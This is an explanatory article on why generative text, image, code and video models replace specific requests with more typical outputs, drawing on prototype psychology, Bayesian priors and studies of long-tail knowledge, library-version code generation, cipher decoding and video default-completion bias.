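# Why generative models answer a specific request with something more typical

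## What counts as replacing a specific request with a typical one

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, video or code from a request, or prompt. Some prompts are loose, such as a request for a birthday poem, while others are exact, such as a request for a clock at 2:35, an article in the style of a particular nineteenth-century magazine, or a picture of a particular local ferry. A recurring error with exact prompts is that the model returns something of the right general kind but more common than what the person asked for. Writers have called versions of this error anachronism, stereotyping and mode collapse, terms that overlap but don't mean the same thing.

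### One request and three letters

Suppose someone asks a language model for a letter by an American Quaker of the 1860s. Quakers belong to the Society of Friends, a Christian denomination that has long objected to war, and many of them still used a distinctive "plain speech" at that time. The historian Thomas Hamm describes its main features in a QuakerSpeak video: numbers instead of the pagan names of days and months, "thee" or "thou" for a single person, and no titles.

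Surviving letters suggest what a faithful answer would look like. On 4 October 1862, two Philadelphia Quakers wrote to relatives travelling in Europe, and their letters went in one cover, according to George Rugg's *Introduction to the Mary Bettle Letters*. In *Mary Bettle Letters*, Elizabeth Williams promises to keep on a servant "until thee comes", and writes "you" when she means the whole family. Much of her letter is household news, such as the scarcity of good cooks, a relative's liver trouble and a visiting doctor's boasts about his peaches. She reports the war with horror but hardly mentions religion, apart from an echo of Scripture about using the world without abusing it. Sophia Jones, in the same collection, prefers "thou wilt", quotes the price of unbleached muslin and argues outright that all wars are wrong.

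Both letters are genuine but differ in grammar and subject, so the request has a range of acceptable answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write as people did between 1831 and 1930, allows for this by including several authentic answers to about a tenth of its questions.

An unsuccessful answer might begin, "Hi Mary, I just wanted to check in and share a quick update." The letter may be competent, but almost anyone writing English today could have sent it. Substitution means delivering the typical neighbour, the most common thing that resembles the request, in place of the specific thing the person asked for. Here the typical neighbour is an ordinary modern letter.

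Another unsuccessful answer might begin: "Verily, dear sister, thou knowest that the Light within doth guide us," and continue in prayer until the last line. (Both openings are invented for comparison.) This is caricature, because the model has kept the category but exaggerated its best-known features. Research on period writing has found similar failures to both. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match period style. The newer models in *Chronologic* tend to overdo the thees, the thous and the piety.

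It is hard to say exactly where caricature starts, but neither "thou" nor piety is an error in itself in a Quaker letter from the 1860s. Jones wrote "thou" in 1862, and so did P. A. Sands, in a letter from Sing Sing, New York, that February. Sands was also openly devout and asked her correspondent to pray for her. William Matchett, a Quaker and emeritus professor of English, recalls in Western Friend's *Some Notes on Quaker Speech* that Friends had largely dropped "thou" and said "thee does". He believed that a novelist whose nineteenth-century Quakers said "thou" did not know Friends. That rule, based on Friends he met from 1939 onwards, is too strict for the 1860s. A letter becomes a caricature when features like "thou" and piety are denser than in genuine letters of the kind and leave no room for details like the cooks and the peaches.

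Both failures are failures of fidelity, the degree to which an output has the specific properties the person asked for. Fidelity covers what a request implies as well as what it states. The loss can be slight. Underwood and colleagues compare a sentence from an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular ...", with a current model's answer, in which the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. All the words in the model's answer existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike "the real cause", doesn't suggest a single cause.

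### What makes something typical

The idea that some members of a category are more typical than others owes much to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. On the traditional view, everything that meets a category's definition belongs to it equally. Rosch asked whether people treat everyday categories this way. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The instructions described the retriever as a very "doggy" dog and the Pekinese as a less doggy one, and added that this had nothing to do with which dog one would rather own.

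The students agreed closely. When Rosch randomly split them into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

Psychologists call the example that people treat as most representative of a category its prototype. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch reviewed experiments in which people were quicker to confirm that a typical member belonged to its category than an untypical one, and tended to name typical members first when they listed a category. Frequency alone does not explain this, because people still produced the most prototypical items first and most often when Rosch's team used artificial categories and controlled how often people encountered each item. Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to shared attributes. The most typical members have the most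 in common with the rest of their category and the least in common with neighbouring ones. If something similar holds for models, a model could tend to produce a typical picture because it shares parts with many other pictures, even if exact copies of it are not especially common in the data.

Rosch warned against treating the prototype as a real object in the mind, calling it a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of degree. The same caution applies to models. Saying that a model has a prototype of a Quaker letter describes which outputs it tends to produce and does not imply that it stores an ideal letter.

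She also observed that people can know which attributes go together and still exaggerate the connection, so that what is true of many members becomes true of all. This exaggeration is close to caricature. Plain speech and pacifism went together in the 1860s, but not always. In *1863*, Griff transcribes a letter from James Clarence Cresson, a Pennsylvania volunteer, who wrote to his uncle "I suppose thee has heard before this of my enlistment" and then described the shelling of Carlisle. It is unclear whether Cresson was himself a Friend, but a writer working from the stereotype would be unlikely to think of a soldier who wrote this way.

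### Errors that resemble substitution

A default is what a model supplies where the request leaves a choice open. Rosch suggested that people similarly assume the normal context when none is given. If someone asks only for "a letter" and the model writes it in modern English, the model has followed the request. A clock showing 10:10 is also a default if the prompt named no time, but it is a substitution if the prompt asked for 2:35.

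Inventing a fact is a different fault from replacing a specific request with a typical one. If someone asks what a Quaker periodical printed in 1862 and the model makes up a passage, the passage may match the period perfectly and still be false. Invention is not a fault when the request is for an imaginary letter. A model can commit both faults at once, for instance by attributing an obscure author's book to a famous one.

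A substitution is harder to notice than a refusal, especially for people who asked because they did not know what the real thing looked like. Underwood and colleagues raise this concern about students who ask a model to speak for the past, since students cannot easily tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

Lack of skill is the hardest cause of error to distinguish from substitution. A model that draws ferries badly will produce varied faults, such as crooked hulls and missing railings, while a model that substitutes may draw a very good ferry of the best-known type, whichever ferry the person named. Substitution therefore produces a predictable error, which is a common alternative to the thing requested. To check for it, a tester would name the expected alternative beforehand, run the same prompt many times and count how many of the wrong outputs match. The tester needs to name it beforehand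 because almost any wrong answer can be made to look typical afterwards.

### Where a model's expectations come from

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict or reconstruct a large body of data. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "My dear", for example, it should give "sister" a fair probability and "carburettor" almost none. Its predictions come to reflect what people have written and how often they wrote it. Some things, such as business emails, appear constantly in the data, while the long tail consists of very many things that each appear rarely, such as the letters of Philadelphia Quakers.

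Training of this kind gives a model a prior, which is how probable it finds an output before the details of the request come into account. Bayes' rule shows how a prior and a request combine:

P(output | request) ∝ P(request | output) × P(output)

The last term is the prior, and the term before it measures how well the request fits a given output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that modern letters are 100,000 times as probable as plain-speech letters before the request is considered, and that the words "American Quaker, 1860s" fit a plain-speech letter 1,000 times better. The modern letter is still 100 times as probable. If the words fit a million times better, the plain-speech letter is 10 times as probable as the modern one. The rule can be useful even if a model doesn't carry out this calculation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*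 that Bayesian models help explain systems that only roughly approximate them.

They also give an example of probability affecting a task where it should be irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the example is useful for the pattern it shows, not as a measure of how well current models count. The two figures also don't establish that GPT-4 was substituting 30 for 29, because they don't show how many of the wrong answers were 30 rather than 28 or 31.

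Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers may show the model example answers, such as a polite reply to a tax question, and train it to respond similarly. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model to score answers in a way that predicts those choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, normally with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. If raters regularly choose the smoother of two letters, the assistant will write smoother letters, whether or not an individual user wants one.

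Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the system converts the prompt into numbers and starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses those numbers to help estimate the noise, then removes some of it. With a prompt for a small wooden ferry, the early steps tend to settle the rough layout of boat and water, and later steps fill in the planks. At the start there is almost no picture to go on, so the estimate depends on the prompt and on what pictures of that kind generally look like.

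Many of these systems also strengthen the influence of the prompt. They make one estimate with the prompt, e(prompt), and one without it, e(none), and combine them:

e = e(none) + w × [e(prompt) − e(none)]

When w is 1, the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt made. This often makes the pictures match the prompt better, but also tends to make the pictures for one prompt more alike.

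### Variety and fidelity

That side effect points to a distinction between variety, which is a property of many outputs, and fidelity, which is how well a single output matches its request. A model asked a hundred times for the Quaker letter could return the same convincing letter every time, with full fidelity and no variety. It could also return a hundred quite different modern letters, all of them wrong. When a question has one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the model should give the same answer every time.

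Fidelity and variety are calculated differently. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives output y to a fixed request, and let f(y) be the fidelity of that output, from 0 to 1. Average fidelity is the sum of p(y) × f(y) over all outputs. A common measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which does not depend on f. A model that always gives the same correct answer has an average fidelity of 1 and an entropy of 0.

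Loss of variety is known as homogenization, or as mode collapse when it occurs within one model. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated note on the website Gwern.net, attributes it to RLHF and similar post-training, and says it is visible only across a whole collection of outputs, not in casual use. The note's examples, which are informal observations rather than experiments, include models that could not produce random numbers and models that steered unrhymed poetry towards rhyme. The poetry example shows how loss of variety and substitution can occur together. A run of rhyming poems is only monotonous if nobody specified a form, but if the user asked for unrhymed verse, each rhyming poem is also a substitution.

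Substitution has three main explanations. One is that the specific thing was so rare in the pretraining data that the model never learned to produce it. Another is that the model did learn it, but its prior for something similar but more typical outweighs the details of the request. The third is that post-training rewards the model partly for matching people's preference for the familiar. More than one of these could be true of the same model, or even of the same letter.

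Whether anyone is at fault is a separate question. A specification failure is a gap between what someone stated or rewarded and what they wanted. The user may have left something out of the prompt, or the developer may have rewarded the wrong thing. Both may also have specified the task well, but the model could not do it.

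## The view that the specific thing was too rare in training

The simplest explanation for substitution is that the model never learned the specific thing. If the training data held five photographs of a named local ferry and many thousands of large car ferries, a model asked for the local ferry has to rely mostly on what it learned from the car ferries.

This would also account for the direction of the error. Statisticians who have only a few observations of something often pull their estimate towards the average for similar things, since a few observations can easily mislead. In its simplest form the calculation is:

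estimate = (n × specific average + k × category average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of examples of the specific thing, and k sets how much weight the category gets. Suppose the named ferry is 12 metres long, ferries in the data average 90 metres, and k is 20. After five examples the estimate is about 74 metres, close to the length of an ordinary car ferry. After 2,000 examples it is just under 13 metres. A neural network does not apply this formula, but it uses the same parameters for many similar things, so pictures of common ferries also affect how it draws a rare one.

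Filling in a rare thing's features from similar, more common things usually helps, because a rare ferry has a hull and a deck like other ferries. It leads to substitution only in the details where the rare thing differs from the common ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model has not learned that the ferry's name fits one boat far better than any other, so the prior determines which boat it produces.

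Whether something is rare in training depends on what one counts. A particular ferry may appear in hundreds of photographs whose captions never name it. A model that learned from them might be able to draw the ferry but would not connect it with its name, so counting photographs would overstate how much the model had to learn from.

### Accuracy and frequency

For language models, the best-known evidence is Kandpal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For each of many trivia questions, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers retrained a model without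 the documents relevant to some of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern for pictures in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which recognise pictures and some of which generate them. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

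performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each equal improvement therefore took ten times as many examples as the one before. BLOOM's results improved by 30 points over three tenfold increases, or about 10 points for each. At that rate, something that appears in ten documents would need 90 more for the first 10 points and another 900 for the next 10.

Both studies mainly measured how often models were right. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure town may give the details of a famous one or make some up, and either answer counts as wrong. The results are good evidence that models do badly on rare things, but they don't show how often models replace the rare thing with a similar, more typical one.

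### Concepts that go missing from generated pictures

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used a program to find the concepts in pictures, so that nobody had to decide which rare things to look for. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pictures from the web, and gave the captions to four image generators trained on the same collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. This gave them one real picture and four generated ones for each caption.

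They next ran every picture through DINOv2, a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. They then passed each list through a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rebuild the list accurately by mixing only a few items from a dictionary of 32,000. After training, many of the items respond to something a person can recognise, such as a palm tree or the shadow under an animal.

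For each concept, the researchers compared how strongly it was active, on average, in the generated and the real pictures:

δ = σ(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so δ is 0.5 when the two averages are equal. The researchers called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of about −2.2, and exaggerated if δ was above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated concepts included wood textures and palm trees. In all four models, the distribution leaned towards suppression.

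Concepts that were common in the real pictures tended to match well, while rare ones, especially rare suppressed ones, often showed large differences. This fits the view that rarity is the cause, but the support is fairly weak. Bohacek and colleagues show the trend in a plot without giving its strength. They also counted frequency in the same 10,000 pictures, so the estimates for concepts that occur in only a handful of them are unreliable. The method also shows that a bird feeder is missing but not what the model drew instead.

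Some of their other results don't fit this view well. White space on documents can hardly be rare on the web, yet all four models suppressed it. If rarity in the shared data were the whole explanation, the four models should also have similar gaps. The two versions of Stable Diffusion did (r = 0.82), but version 1.5's gaps correlated much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Finally, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with further training on human preferences matched the mix of concepts in the real pictures more closely than the original did, although both had the same pretraining data.

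### Software versions

Software is a cleaner test because there is less room to argue about whether an answer is faithful. Most programs call functions from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. A library's functions and the inputs they accept, called parameters, make up its API (application programming interface). A new version may rename a function or change its parameters, so code written for one version may crash under another. Many projects stay on old versions for years, so programmers often need code for a version that is neither the newest nor the most popular.

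In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They installed each version and checked its functions against its documentation, so they could separate functions that stayed the same in every version from those that appeared, disappeared or changed. The test has about 124,000 items of three kinds. The model either fills in a missing function call in real code, names a function from a description, or writes out a function's full list of parameters from memory, given its name and a version number.

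All 13 models did worse on the functions that had changed. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, averaged 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on changed ones. Qwen3.5 35B, the weakest, averaged 63.3 and 54.7. The gap widened towards the most recent versions, while scores on unchanged functions stayed nearly flat. We would expect this if models rely on similar, more common examples when the specific one is rare. A model can write an unchanged function correctly for a version it has hardly seen, because the function is the same in code for every other version.

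Recent versions are also more likely to fall after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. That cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern even though their cutoffs were later than every version in the test. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training. This is plausible, since people keep publishing code for a version long after its release, but the researchers inferred it without counting the code in the models' training data.

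Two further results suggest that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. The three sizes of Qwen3.5 learned from the same data, and although the larger ones scored higher, all three declined in almost the same way on more recent versions. Letting GPT-5.1 reason also did not close the gap between its scores on unchanged and changed functions. On PyTorch, that gap grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. Reasoning can help a model use what it has learned, but a model cannot easily deduce what a parameter was called in a particular release.

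Telling a model which library version to use made almost no difference to its choice of function. Without reasoning, adding the version number changed accuracy on changed PyTorch functions by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models have little version-specific knowledge for the number to elicit. The same result could occur if a model had learned the details but the number was too weak a cue to elicit them.

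Not all of the wrong answers are anachronisms. The table shows the percentages of different answers that two OpenAI models gave for PyTorch functions that had changed. The rows for choosing a function do not quite add up to 100.

| Model and task | Correct | Wrong function that exists in the requested version | From another version only | Not found in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, choosing a function | 62.9 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
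| GPT-5.5, choosing a function | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1, listing parameters | 61.5 | – | 11.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.5, listing parameters | 87.1 | – | 6.3 | 6.5 |

When models chose the wrong function, they almost never took it from another version. They usually picked a different function that existed in the requested version, or made one up. Wrong parameters came from other versions more often. About half of GPT-5.5's wrong parameters for PyTorch belonged to another version of the same function, as did about 30% of GPT-4.1's. These are good candidates for substitution, but the categories don't show whether the other version is more common. Cipollone and colleagues say that models which pick the wrong function fall back on frequently used ones. That would also be substitution, but their categories don't measure how often programmers use each function.

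In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks, each with a list of exact library versions drawn from 202 versions of 36 libraries. They then ran and tested each generated program with those versions installed. GPT-4.1-mini was the best at writing programs from scratch, passing all the tests on 27.8% of tasks at its first attempt. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 23.9%. Both models are old by late 2026.

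DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4% on HumanEval+, a common programming test with no version requirements. This comparison exaggerates the effect of versions, because HumanEval+ consists of short functions and is easier in other ways. On version-specific tasks, DeepSeek-V3 did much better, at 66.2%, when it only had to adapt a program that worked with other versions, but such a program already contains most of the solution.

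Wu and colleagues do not report how many errors came from a more common version either. Their closest measure is whether a working program avoids deprecated functions, which still work but are no longer recommended by a library's developers. On 82 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote 25 working programs, and only 18 of them avoided deprecated functions.

A proper count needs an expected alternative, and *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggests how to find one. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to state which library versions their code needed. The models converged on a small set of popular releases, which were 9 to 31 months older than each model's cutoff. These choices are defaults, but a test that asks for other versions could use them as the expected alternatives.

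### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Rarity in training explains the substitution only if models also tend to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. A model that has never learned what a ferry looks like could instead say so, ask for a photograph or search for one.

Anyone who has to guess does best to choose the most common answer, so guesses will often look like typical neighbours of the thing requested. Guessing never lowers the score on a test that counts only right answers. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

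Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that scores models in the second way. The company, which compares AI models, also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This figure is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it varied widely between leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, although it came second in accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with a rate of 4% would give 16 wrong answers among the remaining 400, while one with a rate of 59% would give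 236.

The rate of guessing can also change without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (These figures predate version 1.1 of the test, which dropped some easy questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the 59%.) If a user asks two models with equal knowledge about the same obscure boat, one may confidently describe a famous boat while the other replies that it doesn't have the answer. How often this happens is unknown, because the rate doesn't distinguish common wrong answers from bizarre ones.

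A model can admit ignorance only if something in the request reveals the gap in its knowledge. In one of the *LibEvoBench* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool and time to reason, but it never searched on any of the 16,444 PyTorch items, even though each one stated the required version. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a familiar function often still runs in the requested version, in which case neither the model nor the programmer gets a warning. Image generators have even less opportunity to decline. A diffusion model on its own always produces a picture, so any refusal or question has to come from another part of the system.

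### What the explanation predicts

If models fail because they lack knowledge, supplying that knowledge should fix the failure. The evidence on this is mixed. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 588 changes to the programming language Rust and its libraries. The models succeeded on 56.1% of tasks when the change came before their cutoff and 32.5% when it came after. Giving them relevant documentation improved success on the later changes by 13.5% on average. Even if that figure is in percentage points, the documentation closed little more than half of the gap.

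It can be hard to tell missing knowledge from habit, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a task that called for a function Rust had made generally available in March 2024. The model used an older, less safe method, but switched to the new function when the researchers told it about the change. They present this as a model defaulting to old patterns even though the new function came before its training cutoff. But the cutoff was April 2024, so the training data probably contained very little code that used the function, and missing knowledge explains the result at least as well.

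Documentation helped much less in the study by Wu and colleagues. With retrieved documentation and code examples, Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate rose from 14.6% to 15.2%, a gain of about two tasks out of 335. In one task that asked for skewness and kurtosis, the model calculated skewness twice, an error the researchers attribute to the model's reliance on the retrieved material. The small overall gain is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the model was small and the retrieved text may not have contained the detail it needed. A stronger test would first confirm that the text contained the answer.

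In *LibEvoBench*, accuracy at filling in missing calls rose by 10 to 20 points when the models received a description of the function. But the description left out the function's name and any mention of versions. It mostly told the models what the missing code was supposed to do, which may not have been clear from the surrounding program, so the gain is weak evidence that version-specific documentation would help.

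The explanation also predicts that models should draw very common objects as requested, even in unusual states. A model that has seen a huge number of clocks should be able to set the hands to any time. Yet image models often draw a clock at 10:10 when asked for a different time. Bohacek and colleagues mention other common subjects, human hands and objects in groups of four, as well-known failures of image models, though a hand with six fingers is better described as poor drawing than as substitution.

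A defender of the view can reply that clocks are common but clocks at 2:35 are rare, particularly with a caption that gives the time. This is reasonable, but it shifts the claim from rare objects to rare combinations. Almost any request is rare if described in enough detail, and models handle many rare combinations well. For example, they correctly use unchanged functions in library versions for which they have seen little code. The difference may be that nothing in the training data conflicts with the unchanged function, whereas the data contains a great many clocks at 10:10. If so, the error depends on how common the typical version is as well as how rare the specific one is.

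## The view that the model knows the specific thing but favours the common one

An image model asked for a clock showing 2:35 might draw one showing 10:10, even though it has learned what 2:35 looks like. On this view, the model can produce the specific thing, and the request makes it more likely, but the common thing starts out so much more probable that it remains the more likely output.

### How the common thing wins

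The argument applies Bayes' rule to two candidates. If we write the rule once for the specific output and once for the common one, then divide the first by the second, we get:

P(specific | request) / P(common | request) = [P(request | specific) / P(request | common)] × [P(specific) / P(common)]

The left side gives the odds of the specific output. The first ratio on the right measures how much better the request fits the specific thing than the common one, and the second compares their priors.

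Suppose the common thing is 1,000 times as frequent as the specific thing, and the words of the request favour the specific thing by 100 to 1. The odds of the specific thing are then 100 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 10. If there are no other candidates, its probability is 1/11, or about 9%. The words would have to favour it by 1,000 to 1 to give it an even chance, and by 9,000 to 1 to give it a 90% chance.

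How often the user gets the specific thing also depends on how the system chooses an output. If it samples outputs in proportion to their probabilities, about one attempt in eleven will give the specific thing, but if it always takes the most probable output, none will.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning to predict that models would do better when the answer is a likely sentence, even on tasks with only one right answer, such as decoding a message. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, and zero times any prior is still zero, so the prior would make no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is unlikely to be perfect, so several near misses keep a little probability, and the prior then helps to decide between the candidates.

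### Decoding unlikely sentences

They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that such ciphers are useful because the right answer can be any string of words, so researchers can vary how probable it is without changing the procedure.

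McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. For a second set, they replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length, and for a third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It also did worse on the shuffled sentences when translating from Pig Latin (28%, against 83% for the originals) and when putting reversed sentences back in order (53%, against 97%).

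Like GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29, these percentages don't show what the model gave instead, but another of the experiments does. The researchers changed one word in each likely sentence to an unlikely word with a similar spelling, producing phrases such as "a bridge of their owl" and "collaborate with otters". They then encoded the sentences and asked the models to decode them. Both models returned the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own", "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". This is direct evidence of substitution, because the researchers had named the expected wrong answer beforehand. They also point out that the same tendency is helpful when the unlikely word is a typing error.

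The cipher was the same throughout, so GPT-4 can't have failed on the unlikely sentences simply because it didn't know the cipher. But it may have known the coded forms of common words better than those of rare ones. When it had to encode sentences in rot-13, so that the likely or unlikely text was the input rather than the output, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones. Familiarity with the words therefore seems to matter, but less than the probability of the answer.

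The prior also does not explain every error. When decoding another cipher, GPT-4 gave "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decision" is a much more common word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which were about ciphers and so made related words more likely.

The effect persisted in o1, which OpenAI trained very differently from its earlier models, to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely, and it tended to use more reasoning on the unlikely ones.

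Reasoning helped more with unusual procedures. Earlier models were much better at joining the first letters of a list of words than the second letters, but o1 scored 100% on the first task and 99.9% on the second. A gap between common and rare procedures reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for words that all began with "i" to be sorted in reverse alphabetical order. These 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how well current models decode messages.

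### Default completion in video models

More recent evidence comes from video models. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, describe "default completion bias", in which a model completes an unusual scene in the most usual way. A model asked for a snowy beach with waves, for example, may show a sunny beach without snow.

The way diffusion models work gives some reason to expect this. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* that at each step the best estimate of the finished picture is an average over all the pictures the noisy one could have come from, and common pictures dominate that average.

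Kang and Zwicker's remedy, default completion repulsion, adjusts classifier-free guidance, the technique described earlier for strengthening a prompt's influence. First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrites the request, replacing only the unusual element with its most common counterpart, so the snowy beach becomes "a tropical beach with waves". The researchers check each rewritten prompt by hand.

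The video model then makes three estimates of the noise at every step: one without a prompt, one with the request and one with the common prompt. These give two pushes:

g = w × [e(prompt) − e(none)]

h = v × [e(common) − e(none)]

The first, g, is the ordinary guidance towards the request. The second, h, shows which way the model would go if the user had asked for the common scene. The researchers set v at 3, which is lower than w. The drift is the difference between the two pushes:

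d = h − g

The last step is a projection, which removes the part of g that lies along the drift:

g* = g − λd, where λ = s × max(d · g, 0) / (d · d)

The dot product d · g is positive when d and g point in broadly the same direction. When it is negative, λ is zero and the method changes nothing. The strength s is zero for the first and last fifths of the process and rises from 0 to 1 in between, so the method does not affect the early steps, which settle the layout of the scene. The model uses e(none) + g* as its final estimate of the noise.

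Putting h − g in place of d makes the effect easier to see:

g* = (1 + λ)g − λh

The method pushes a little harder towards the request and subtracts some of the push towards the common scene.

Kang and Zwicker tried this on Mochi, an open video model, with 50 prompts in each of eight categories. They used GPT-4o to judge from frames of each video whether it showed the common scene instead of the one requested. The last two columns give the percentage of videos that showed the common scene.

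| Category | Example of a request | Common alternative | Mochi alone | With repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A snowy beach with waves | A tropical beach with waves | 48 | 36 |
| Time | A rainbow at night | A rainbow during the day | 46 | 40 |
| Object in an unusual place | A lighthouse in a grassy meadow | A lighthouse on a rocky coast | 42 | 28 |
| Attribute | A glowing clay pot | A clay pot under natural lighting | 58 | 40 |
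| Scale | A tiny bench on a coin | A bench on the ground | 36 | 28 |
| Context | A kitchen in the middle of a highway | A kitchen inside a house | 32 | 26 |
| Material or state | An ice sculpture melting in the snow | The same scene without the melting | 72 | 18 |
| Density | A lightly crowded subway platform at peak hours | A crowded subway platform at peak hours | 44 | 32 |
| All | | | 47 | 31 |

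Two other video models, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, had rates of 38% and 52% without the method. The test comes closer to measuring substitution than most studies of rarity, because the judge was looking for a particular common alternative.

Some of the differences are small, such as the improvement for time, which is three videos out of 50. More than a third of the overall gain comes from the material category, where some requests are hard to judge, such as "a wet fire burning with visible flames". GPT-4o wrote the common prompts and scored the results, and Kang and Zwicker did not have independent people check its scores.

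They also tried the simpler remedy of giving Mochi the common prompt as a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid. This often produced nearly black frames. A snowy beach and a tropical beach are both beaches, so pushing away from everything in the tropical one also removes much of the snowy one.

### Whether the common prompt reproduces the error

If the model is falling back on a default, its faulty video of a snowy beach should look like its video of an ordinary beach. Kang and Zwicker checked this by running Mochi on the common prompt alone, and report that the results closely resembled the faulty ones. The word "snowy" therefore made little visible difference, which supports the view that the model favours the common scene. A model that was merely bad at snow would be more likely to show grey smears or a white sea.

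However, they show this comparison for only three prompts and do not measure the resemblance. By their own description, one of the three does not match well. Asked for a glowing clay pot, Mochi kept the unusual attribute but not the object and made a glowing sphere, while the common prompt gave a dimly lit clay pot.

Even a perfect match would not explain why the word had no effect, because a model that had never learned what snow on a beach looks like might also produce an ordinary beach.

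The success of the repulsion method is better evidence that Mochi had the knowledge. Nobody retrained Mochi or showed it a snowy beach, and GPT-4o contributed only a description of the scene to avoid, so the snow had to come from what Mochi had already learned. But this argument works best for unusual combinations of familiar things. Mochi could combine what it knew about snow and beaches, whereas it couldn't work out what a particular local ferry looks like from other boats. The method also reduced the number of faulty videos by only about a third.

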